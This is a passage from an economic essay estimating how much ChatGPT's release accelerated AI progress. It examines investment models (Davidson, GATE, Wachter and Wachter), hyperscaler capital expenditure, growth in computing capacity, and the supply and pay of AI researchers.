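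The commenter also argued that a new company at the frontier shows that competition is possible, which makes others more likely to invest. This could raise the gain above N months if those investors would never have come otherwise, because inputs could then be permanently higher. In a field whose inputs grow by 50% a year, they would have to be permanently higher by more than about 11% for the gain to exceed a three-month wait. This could happen, but neither side offered evidence that it had.

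The size of the gain below that limit depends on what investors respond to, and the author described two possibilities. ChatGPT may have created as much excitement as the field could absorb, so that only time limited how fast money and people could arrive afterward. In that case, an earlier ChatGPT would have brought them in earlier. Alternatively, investment may depend on how good the best visible systems are. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and just as able to earn money without ChatGPT, so the date of ChatGPT would have mattered little as long as GPT-4 kept its release date. The author expected the truth to lie in between, with revenue as an important factor.

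The author also argued that companies already active before ChatGPT did most of the work in the months before GPT-4, and had enough money to work at nearly full speed without the boom. This argument is weaker than it looks, because data centres ordered in those months would have opened long after GPT-4. The author also pointed out an effect in the other direction: a later ChatGPT would have delayed policymakers' attention to AI.

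Timing had also changed the author's view of careful AI companies. In mid-2022 the author had worried about this kind of acceleration, but after ChatGPT there seemed to be much less of it left for any one company to set off.

### Davidson's wake-up

Economic models replace guesses about investors with explicit rules. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used one in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) to estimate how quickly AI might go from being able to do a fifth of all mental work to being able to do all of it. He assumed that before then, governments, militaries and the leaders of large technology companies would realise that AI could produce tens of trillions of dollars a year. This "wake up", as Davidson calls it, would happen by the time AI was producing that much, and probably much earlier, after some impressive demonstrations. After wake up, investment would grow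 about as fast as physical limits allowed.

| Growth rate per year | Without wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 75% | 97% at first, later 22% |
| AI chips in the world | 20% | 22% |
| Spending on chip research | 5% | 17% |
| Spending on AI software research | 20% | 25% |

These are continuous rates, so 97% multiplies spending by about 2.6 each year. The upper two figures without wake-up come from Davidson's rough forecasts that spending on the largest run would grow 400-fold and chips fivefold from 2022 to 2030.

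He called his numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and chose them by analogy. For chips, he looked at the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, the output of weapons factories in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He derived a range from each and averaged the midpoints to get 22%. For chip research, he considered American defence research in the 1950s, which grew by 15% a year; space research, which grew by 36% from a small base; and recent growth of 17% to 19% at the chip companies ASML and Nvidia. For software research, he started from the number of people publishing on computer vision, which rose by about 20% a year after adjustments for pay, and added a little for the extra demand.

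The 97% for the largest training run combines the 22% growth in chips with 75% growth in the share of the world's chips that one run uses. Davidson's report is inconsistent about the growth in this share, giving 110% in the detailed discussion and 75% in the summary. Neither rate can last. He thought one run could use at most about a tenth of the world's computing power in a year, so the share could rise by a factor of somewhere between ten and a few thousand. After that, the largest run can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. An earlier wake-up would reach this limit sooner, but a later one would eventually reach it too.

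Research spending behaves differently because Davidson's ceilings on it are further away. Suppose wake-up happens a year earlier. By the formula T(1 − n/n′), chip research eventually gets about eight and a half months ahead, because wake-up more than triples its growth rate. Software research gains less than two and a half months, because it was already growing nearly as fast as Davidson thought it could. A trigger therefore advances research more in an industry that has not yet responded to AI than in one already growing about as fast as it can.

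The gain in chips would take a long time to appear. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative chip research had recently produced about 5.2 doublings in computing per dollar. If research grew by 17% a year, computing per dollar would eventually grow by 88% a year, but he expected this to take more than ten years because decades of past research make up most of the total. He worried that this was too cautious, because he had modelled faster growth in spending without a sudden jump at wake-up. His shorter account, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, adds that money might also turn into progress slowly because new staff can take years to contribute at the frontier.

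Davidson's model estimates when advanced AI will arrive and how long AI will take to move between different levels of ability. It does not estimate the effect of an early release, because the date of wake-up depends on assumptions about how capable AI has become. Davidson noted in passing that training larger models early, which might seem safer because it would leave less room for a sudden jump later, might also cause wake-up and so bring advanced AI forward "by many years", but he gave no calculation. At the rates in his table, advanced AI would arrive many years sooner only if wake-up also came many years early.

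Some of Davidson's guesses now look low, at least for spending. He said he would be surprised if the supply of chips grew by more than 40% after wake-up, which is about 49% in ordinary annual terms. Wachter and Wachter found that capital expenditure at the five large technology companies rose by 69% in 2025. Part of that rise may reflect higher prices, so it does not refute him.

### What investors know in GATE

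Davidson chose the growth of investment, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, calculates it. Each year, a single imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, chip research, software research and other capital, so as to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. More investment allows larger training runs, which let AI do a larger share of all work, and the extra output can fund still more investment.

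In the standard version, the planner knows from the start exactly how much computing power it will take to automate each share of work. ChatGPT could not have changed investment in such a world, because the planner would have taken everything it revealed into account years earlier.

An optional extension removes some of this knowledge. The planner starts with several possible relationships between training compute and automation, and gives each a probability. They are all the same up to a point, after which some level off. For example, the planner might see a 40% chance that automation will stop at 30% of all work, a 30% chance that it will stop at 60%, and a 30% chance that it will reach 100%. Once a larger model does more than 30% of the work, the planner rules out the first possibility. The probability of full automation rises from 30% to 50%, and the planner revises the investment plan.

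In this version, a surprise demonstration can therefore matter only if it comes from a larger training run than any before. The planner learns what a model can do as soon as it is trained. OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT months before the release, so the planner would have responded in early 2022, and the public release would have had no further effect. GATE does not capture what seems to have been ChatGPT's main effect, which was to show many people something that a few already knew.

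The surprises can also only be good, because GATE assumes that AI can eventually automate everything, and larger runs can only rule out the pessimistic possibilities. The planner is never discouraged by a disappointing model. In another extension, the planner undervalues research because companies do not capture all its benefits. The planner never learns from the results that research is more valuable than expected, so a successful demonstration could not correct the mistake.

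GATE's levels of AI investment are much higher than real ones. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, which is 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Elsewhere, Epoch AI calls the prediction dubious and says that real investors hold back because they are unsure of their returns. But including uncertainty about how much AI will be able to automate does not close the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, GATE can still allocate more than a fifth of the world's output to AI under that uncertainty. Epoch AI had not yet fitted the model to real data.

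If real investors are nearly that far below the best level, a demonstration that changes their minds could have a very large effect. GATE cannot show how large, because it has no separate companies, investors or share prices. It cannot represent a company holding back a product, rushing one out or spending more because a rival has done so. It therefore leaves out the race between Google and Microsoft, which accounted for part of Habryka's estimate. A user could compare two runs of GATE in which the planner learns the same thing at different dates. The difference would be a lead, but the user would have to supply both dates.

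### Reading managers' beliefs from their spending

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, inferring expectations from investment. They assume that companies invest to maximise their value and ask how much more productive AI would have to be to justify the spending. They use the capital expenditure of the same five companies, which totals $2,452 billion for 2024 to 2027. The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts, and the 2027 figure is an estimate based on their contracts and plans.

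The calculation starts from 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that this was just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it. In the model, the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. When productivity jumps, companies buy the extra equipment and then replace what wears out. For their spending to total $2,452 billion over four years, productivity in the AI sector must have jumped by a factor of about 2.7.

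Even if no further jump follows, this adds about 5% to American output by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. One more jump would bring the total gain to about 20%, and two would bring it to 58%.

The factor of 2.7 describes what managers believe, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. The managers could be caught up in a bubble. Each could also be building for a market that only one company can win, in which case their combined investment would exceed what the technology justifies. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and still get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This makes it less likely that rivalry explains all the spending, but it does not rule out shared optimism.

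The assumed level of spending without the jump matters more for estimating the effect of an early advance. Wachter and Wachter assume that spending would have stayed at $155 billion a year. If it had grown by an ordinary 20% a year from 2022, it would have totalled about $1,200 billion from 2024 to 2027, nearly half the total that they attribute to the jump. In addition, productivity in their model means productivity in selling AI services, which may rise without AI research going any faster.

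The timing of the investment fits poorly with a single surprise. In standard models where companies need time to expand, investment leaps after a surprise and then slows. Wachter and Wachter note that spending on AI has instead accelerated. It was flat in 2023, grew by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the companies forecast that it will nearly double in 2026. Wachter and Wachter suggest that slow manufacturing and power shortages may be the reason. Managers may also have raised their expectations several times as better models came out, in which case ChatGPT would have caused only part of the boom.

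The calculation cannot separate these explanations. It also contains no information about T, because it uses only the four-year total. If managers had learned the same thing from GPT-4 a few months later and still spent $2,452 billion by the end of 2027, the answer would still be 2.7.

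## Spending and computing capacity after ChatGPT

The closest comparison for ChatGPT is OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, a large advance that few people outside AI research noticed at first. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2, but *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay, says people generally scoffed at the huge expense for moderately better test scores.

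*Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) expected GPT-3 to set off projects 100 times as large at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. An overhang exists when people could already build a far more capable system but have not noticed that they can. Jones put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so they could easily have found $1 billion for a much larger model. Their executives only had to stop treating language models as speculative research and start asking when they would make a profit.

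The executives did not fund the hundredfold increase within months. Nine months later, Andy Jones conceded that he had wrongly assumed others would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he had, and that persuading people with large budgets was much harder than he had thought. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 70 times as much computation for GPT-4, released in March 2023, as for GPT-3, and Google used about 170 times as much as GPT-3 for Gemini Ultra, released that December. The hundredfold increase took about three years.

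Capital expenditure rose after GPT-3, but mostly for other reasons. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2021), an annual review by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent 32% more in 2020 than in 2019, although Google's own spending fell. *Follow the CAPEX* (2022) reports a further 28% rise in 2021. Much of this money went into Amazon's warehouses during the pandemic. Amazon then cut back, and *Follow the CAPEX* (2023) puts the three companies' spending growth in 2022 at only 2.5%, with no sign yet of enthusiasm for AI. In the month ChatGPT was released, Futuriom's *Cloud Hyperscalers Cut Capex* (2022) reported that Alphabet's spending growth had dropped to 7%, from 26% a year earlier.

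GPT-3 changed some researchers' minds about larger models. In 2020, a commenter on Andy Jones's post argued that Google's laboratories had not trained models as large as GPT-3 because they did not believe that size alone would work. Two years later, the same commenter thought both laboratories had moved enormously towards larger models. But GPT-3 did not increase spending across the whole industry, because it did not reach the executives and investors whom ChatGPT later reached.

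Visibility may be only part of the explanation. ChatGPT was also more capable than GPT-3 and easier to use, and it appeared when large companies had just cut other spending and could redirect money. Still, GPT-3 is good evidence that investment can stay almost unchanged after a large advance if few people with money to spend notice it.

### Capital expenditure since 2019

From 2019 to 2022, capital expenditure at Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew by an average of 20% a year. The table compares their later spending with what they would have spent if that growth had continued. The later figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, except those for 2026, which are company forecasts collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

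| Year | Capital expenditure | With 20% growth from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $73.5 billion | |
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $124 billion | |
| 2022 | $127 billion | $127 billion |
| 2024 | $212 billion | $183 billion |
| 2025 | $344 billion | $220 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $585–595 billion | $264 billion |

For two years, total spending stayed close to its earlier trend. Wachter and Wachter's total for five companies was roughly flat in 2023, and in 2024 the three companies spent only about 16% more than they would have at the old growth rate. Spending moved far from that trend in 2025 and 2026.

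The 20% path is only a rough guide to what would have happened without ChatGPT, because it includes the pandemic warehouses and starts from a low year. Google had renewed its servers every four years since 2006 but skipped the renewal due in 2022. It spent $31.5 billion that year, when Fitzgerald would have expected $45 billion or more. Google would probably have made up some of that spending later even without ChatGPT.

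Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* gives a faster growth rate, about 70% a year, for the same three companies plus Meta and Oracle. Together they spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Epoch AI counts from 2023, when spending was low. From 2022 to 2025, spending by Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew by about 39% a year. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* reports growth of almost 180% over three years for a wider group of companies, or about 41% a year. The earlier example of a boom that raised spending growth from 20% to 70% therefore fits the hyperscalers only if growth is measured from the 2023 low.

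The companies responded at different times, as Fitzgerald's figures show:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +45% | +83% | +56% |
| Google | about flat | +63% | +74% |
| Meta | fell | +40% | +84% |
| Amazon's cloud division | fell | about doubled | +81% |

Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, was the first to expand. Google did not start building much faster until more than a year after its "code red". Total spending understates the early response, however. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023 while the hyperscalers' total spending hardly grew, so some of the money for AI chips must have come out of other projects. Meta, for example, cut its total spending while redirecting investment towards AI.

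Spending accelerated again in 2026. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies forecast $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year, and he thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. The rapid growth in demand for coding agents is a more likely reason for that rise than ChatGPT, which was more than three years old by then. Attributing all spending since 2022 to ChatGPT would credit it with the effects of several later advances.

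### How much computing the money bought

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. In October 2026 it estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. It found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

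Epoch AI estimates that the computing power Nvidia sold each quarter was almost flat from the second quarter of 2022 to the fourth, then more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2023. By the fourth quarter of 2023, Nvidia was selling 5.8 times as much computing power as a year earlier, because it sold 2.7 times as many chips and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful.

Nvidia was already shipping the H100 before ChatGPT came out, so customers would have moved to it anyway, though perhaps more slowly. ChatGPT contributed more to the rise in the number of chips than to the improvement in each one. Higher chip prices do not explain the surge in spending. Epoch AI uses a price of about $25,000 for an H100 and $12,000 for the older A100, but an H100 does about three times as much work, so customers paid about a third less for the same computing power.

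The surge looks more like a jump in the level of inputs than a lasting rise in their growth rate. Nobody has measured how fast added capacity would have grown without ChatGPT. If it would have grown by a factor of 2.5 in 2023, as it did in later years, then the surge multiplied it by a further 2.4, equal to about 11 months of growth at the later rate. The gain would be larger if growth without ChatGPT had been slower. But if GPT-4 would have set off the same jump a few months later, added capacity would soon have reached the same level without ChatGPT, and the gain would have been temporary.

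Since 2024, computing capacity has grown faster than spending because chips keep improving. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and estimates that if spending grew 70% a year, computing capacity would grow two- to threefold each year.

Shortages reduced this gain in 2026. By May the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30%, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a laboratory spends four times as much while rents rise by 30%, it gets about 3.1 times as many hours on the same kind of chip. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another, which may be well above the usual price. Such a deal moves existing chips from one laboratory to another without adding any to the field.

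### A trend that became more expensive

The largest training runs were growing very fast long before ChatGPT. Epoch AI found that training compute for leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. It tested whether the growth rate for notable models had changed, and no statistical model with such a change fitted the data reliably better than steady exponential growth. Among the ten largest models at any time, it found that growth slowed around 2018. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at four- to fivefold growth a year would have predicted the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra almost exactly.

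The test could easily have missed an effect of ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year for notable models since February 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8. GPT-4 is also weak evidence of the boom's effect, because OpenAI released it less than four months after ChatGPT, too soon for the new money to have paid for it. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described the trend as four to five times a year, but it had limited data on the leading closed models after early 2025.

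Even if the boom did not speed up the growth of training computation, it may have had a large effect, because sustaining that growth became much more expensive. If training computation quadruples each year and chips provide 30% more computing per dollar, the cost of the largest run roughly triples each year. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, it would pass $1 billion in early 2025 and $10 billion in early 2027. Final runs use only about a tenth of research computing, so the whole research effort would cost perhaps ten times as much.

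OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was far too small to pay such sums. Google or Microsoft could have afforded the first few years, as Andy Jones pointed out in 2020, but it is less clear that they would have wanted to. Suppose that without the boom, growth in training compute had slowed from fourfold to twofold a year at the start of 2024. The 16-fold increase that took two years at the actual rate would then have taken four, and the gap would still be growing. This would be a real speedup, even though a chart of training compute would show only the old trend continuing.

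Investors funded the laboratories' growing spending on computing. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that the capital going to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was growing by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5 a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

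Customers now provide much of the money. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue rate at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Because this revenue depends on how useful the models are, it preserves the time gained from an early advance but does not make later progress faster.

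The laboratories have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple capacity each year would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. An earlier boom reaches this limit sooner, so some of its gains are growth that would otherwise have come later.

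### Research and customers

Much of the new computing capacity does not go to research on leading models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI labs at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google uses about half of its AI computing capacity for cloud customers. In mid-2025, Meta used roughly half of its own to choose which posts and advertisements to show users.

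The laboratories also have to divide their chips between research and customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing only three- to fourfold. Companies may respond by moving chips from research to customers. If a laboratory's total computing quadruples while the share for research falls from 60% to 45%, its research computing only triples.

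Newer hardware relieves some of the pressure because it has improved most at serving customers. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A company can therefore serve the same number of agents with a smaller share of its computing power. It is hard to know how companies have divided their computing between research and customers, because Epoch AI found enough data to separate research computing from other costs at only three of them: Anthropic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai.

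### Shortages, debt and local opposition

Chipmakers could not meet demand. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. The processors themselves were not the limit. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. Part of any increase in chip spending may therefore go toward higher memory prices.

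Slow construction and limited power have not stopped growth so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Money may become a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that capital expenditure at the five largest American hyperscalers has been growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has been growing by 23%. On those trends, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta each had capital expenditure above their operating cash flow in that quarter. Fitzgerald calculates that the cash left over at these three companies and Microsoft fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion.

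They can still borrow or sell shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Epoch AI concluded in its study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But funding from outside investors can stop more suddenly than a company's own cash flow. S&P Global (2026) describes a usual cycle in which companies keep building until the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it, and then cut back.

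How a financial limit affects the field's lead depends on where companies get their cash. Most of it still comes from businesses such as search, advertising and cloud storage, which would have been about as large on a given date whether ChatGPT came out in 2022 or 2023. If companies could spend only that cash, an early boom and a later one would end up at the same level of investment, and the lead would shrink. Borrowing postpones this if lenders expect AI revenue to cover the loans.

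The data centres have also made the boom visible to people who may never invest in AI. Residents near proposed sites often object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, and in November 2026 some American communities voted on ballot measures about data centres.

It is too early to tell how much local opposition will reduce data centre construction, since developers can look for other towns. If opposition grows in response to building, a later boom would have met it later, and the early boom's lead would hardly change. If restrictions would have come at about the same date anyway, the early boom has an advantage, because companies had already built data centres that the restrictions would have blocked. A limit on the total power available to data centres would reduce the lead by letting a later boom catch up.

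### Davidson's forecast

Davidson's growth rates for the period after "wake-up" look low beside these figures. His rates are continuous, so annual growth of 70% is equivalent to 53% in his terms, and a 2.5-fold annual increase is equivalent to 92%. His forecast for chips also leaves out improvements in their performance, which he modelled separately. Excluding a performance improvement of 30% a year reduces the 92% to about 65%.

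| Continuous growth per year | Davidson after wake-up | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, judged by hyperscaler spending | 22% | 53% |
| AI chips, judged by added capacity | 22% | 65% |
| Spending on the largest training run | 97% at first | roughly 112–135% |

Both measures of chip growth are imperfect, because capital expenditure includes buildings and reflects higher prices, while the estimate from added capacity depends on how fast chips improve. But both are above the 40% that Davidson said would surprise him, and his forecast without wake-up was only 20%. He therefore underestimated the growth of chips whether or not wake-up has happened.

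The estimate for training runs assumes that computation grew four- to fivefold a year and that the cost per calculation fell as fast as chips improved. Better use of the same chips could make the true figure lower. The growth in training compute is poor evidence that ChatGPT caused a wake-up, because compute was already growing that fast before the release.

Davidson based his growth rates on how quickly industries can expand their factories. AI chip production may have grown faster than that so far by taking a larger share of existing factories, which would explain why processors were not a bottleneck in 2025. If so, growth could fall towards his rates once AI chips use most of the available production lines and each further increase requires a new factory.

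## Hiring, pay and the supply of researchers after ChatGPT

An AI company can rent chips almost at once, but new researchers take years to train. An American student who chose computer science because of ChatGPT and enrolled in autumn 2023 would normally graduate in 2027. Someone who began a doctorate at the same time might finish in 2028 or 2029. Only short master's courses could have produced many extra graduates by 2025. Almost everyone AI companies hired in the first three years of the boom had therefore at least started training before ChatGPT came out.

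When many employers compete for a nearly fixed number of researchers, pay rises and people change jobs, but only recruits from outside AI increase the number of people in the field. A physicist can switch to AI this year, while a student who would otherwise have studied law needs at least four years to enter the field.

### When research money becomes pay

Spending on researchers is the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. Romer (2001) uses this identity in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* to show that a larger research budget does not necessarily buy more research. If budgets rise by 50% and pay rises by 30%, the number of researchers rises by only about 15% (1.5 / 1.3 ≈ 1.15).

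The table shows how much this affects the field's lead, using the formula ln(m)/n for a permanent 50% rise in budgets. It assumes that researchers are the only input and that their number would otherwise grow by 20% a year.

| Rise in pay | Rise in research labour | Eventual lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 36% | 1.7 years |
| 30% | 15% | 9 months |
| 50% | None | None |

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, the economist Austan Goolsbee (1998) looked for this effect by comparing the pay of American scientists and engineers with changes in federal research spending from 1968 to 1994. The pay data came from the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households. During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. By Goolsbee's estimates, which Romer reports,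 this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If all spending on physicists had risen by 11%, more than half of the increase would have gone into higher pay, and the amount of work they did would have risen by only about 4.5%. This is a rough guide, since the federal government paid for only some of their work.

The differences between professions support Goolsbee's explanation. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), he found large effects for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers, who did little defence work. If engineers' pay had been rising for some general reason, both groups should have gained.

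Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government funding produces may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, between a quarter and a third of the apparent gain was really higher pay. He also found that companies that received no federal money had to pay more for the same engineers, so they could afford less research of their own.

Later studies point to smaller effects on pay. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (Wolff and Reinthaler, 2008) found that subsidies raised business research spending by roughly 20% more than research employment. If a subsidy increased employment by 10%, for example, spending would rise by about 12%, and some of the difference could be higher pay. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012) studied Dutch companies from 1997 to 2004. When the share of researchers' pay covered by a tax incentive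 rose by 10%, their pay rose by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. If higher pay had soon attracted more researchers, the effect should have faded. Employees may also have bargained for part of the tax saving, which could happen even without a shortage.

The strongest challenge to Goolsbee comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019). They used data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and on thousands of French firms. A simple comparison could mislead because governments might give research money to industries that are already growing or struggling, so they relied on changes in defence research spending, which often follow wars and elections. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, its research staff grew by 5.6% in the international data and 3.9% in the French data. Employment rose about as much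 as private research spending did, and pay did not clearly rise. However, the pay estimates and the international employment estimate are imprecise.

Moretti and colleagues suggest that researchers moved in easily from other industries or countries. If so, their result and Goolsbee's can both be right. An engineer who leaves a carmaker for an aircraft company adds to research in the aircraft industry but not to the number of engineers. Goolsbee studied whole professions, which don't grow when their members change jobs within them. After ChatGPT, the AI field could recruit from a large pool of programmers, physicists and mathematicians, but very few people in 2022 had helped train a leading model.

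AI companies also divide their budgets differently from most research organisations. In the universities Romer describes, equipment took only 5% to 7% of research spending. OpenAI expected to spend more than four times as much on computing and data in 2022 as on staff. If a company with that budget received 50% more money, raised pay by 30% and could not hire anyone, it could still buy 54% more computing at constant prices. Higher pay would leave most of the new money for computing, so the effect of that money on research depends mostly on how much more the same people can do with extra computing.

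### Booms and gluts in engineering

If high pay persists, more students should eventually train for the field. The economist Richard Freeman argued that this response tends to overshoot. His *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976) covers the American engineering market from 1948 to 1972. In a cobweb model, students choose a subject based on current pay. When demand for engineers rises, starting pay goes up and more students enrol, but they take about four years to graduate. Pay stays high in the meantime and attracts still more students. When these students graduate into a crowded market, pay drops, and enrolment falls until there is another shortage. In a 1988 thesis, Syverson extended Freeman's model to 1986 and found that it still followed enrolment closely, with research spending and engineers' relative starting pay among the important influences.

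Petroleum engineering later went through a similar cycle. In *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"*, Freeman and Salzman (2018) describe how oil companies raised starting pay in the early 2000s after decades of little hiring. The number of graduates began to climb within two to three years, and by 2015 it was five times the level of 2005–2006. Two leading departments in Texas had tried to limit admissions because they feared a glut, but other universities took the students. By the time oil prices fell, more students were graduating than the industry was hiring.

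Students may be less short-sighted than Freeman's model assumes. Ryoo and Rosen's *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004) found that enrolment responds strongly to career prospects, but that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fits the data reasonably well. The National Academies' *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) notes that such a model implies milder swings than a cobweb model, but may suit doctoral researchers less well because their training takes much longer. A biomedical doctorate can take six years or more, while the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health budget took five.

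Immigration can shorten the wait for new researchers. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) argues that skilled-worker visas let employers adjust the number of engineers within about a year, which makes the cycles faster and the changes in pay smaller. Foreign students have also responded more strongly than Americans. According to Romer, the number of American citizens earning science and engineering doctorates each year rose from about 8,000 in 1986 to 10,000 in 1995, while the number of non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. But when an immigrant was already doing AI research abroad, the move increases the number of researchers in the United States without changing the worldwide total.

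A delay in training researchers, like a delay in construction, postpones the lead from an early advance but does not make it much smaller. A glut of researchers is more dangerous, because people who cannot find research jobs may leave the field for good.

### Who joined the AI companies

OpenAI had about 300 staff in 2022 and about 770 by November 2023. The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026) reports a plan to more than triple the company's Dublin staff to 350, with jobs in research, engineering and business operations. These figures include non-researchers and people hired from rival laboratories, so they give only a loose upper limit on how many researchers OpenAI added to the field.

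Many programmers were looking for work when the boom began. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft announced tens of thousands more over the next two months. In mid-2025, technology job postings on Indeed were still about a third below their level before the pandemic. This suggests that AI companies could recruit ordinary software engineers from outside the field without raising pay much. Postings count vacancies, so they cannot show how many researchers AI gained.

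Experienced AI researchers were much harder to find. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. OpenAI told its staff that it was reviewing their pay in response. These offers went to people who already worked on AI at a leading laboratory, so they are evidence of researchers moving between companies. If a researcher stays because their employer matches the offer, the higher pay leads to more research only if it persuades them to work harder or stay in the field longer.

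Pay rises were not limited to a few stars. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the British company had an average of 110 employees that year and staff costs of £258 million. OpenAI's forecast of staff costs for 2022 works out at about $300,000 per employee. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the British one includes share awards, whose cost depends on the value of OpenAI's shares, and the forecast may not. The British figure is also an average for one office. Still, it is hard to explain without intense competition for a small group of people. It is evidence about researchers' pay, but it doesn't show how many researchers were new to the field.

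Researchers also moved in the other direction. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes people OpenAI hired from other technology companies or projects, including a prominent researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Most of the others were hired to work on sales, marketing or partnerships rather than research.

Moves between laboratories can still affect progress, because a researcher may get more done at a company with more chips and may bring useful ideas. But a company can also gain from a hire simply because a competitor loses that researcher. *Defensive Hiring* argues that large companies recruit researchers partly to raise wage costs for possible new rivals, and that this works best when researchers are scarce. It uses this theory to help explain why American productivity growth slowed even as the number of researchers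 and their pay rose. If some AI companies hired for this reason, part of their spending on researchers slowed the field down. This would be difficult to prove, because companies would make large offers whether they wanted to do more research or to weaken a rival.

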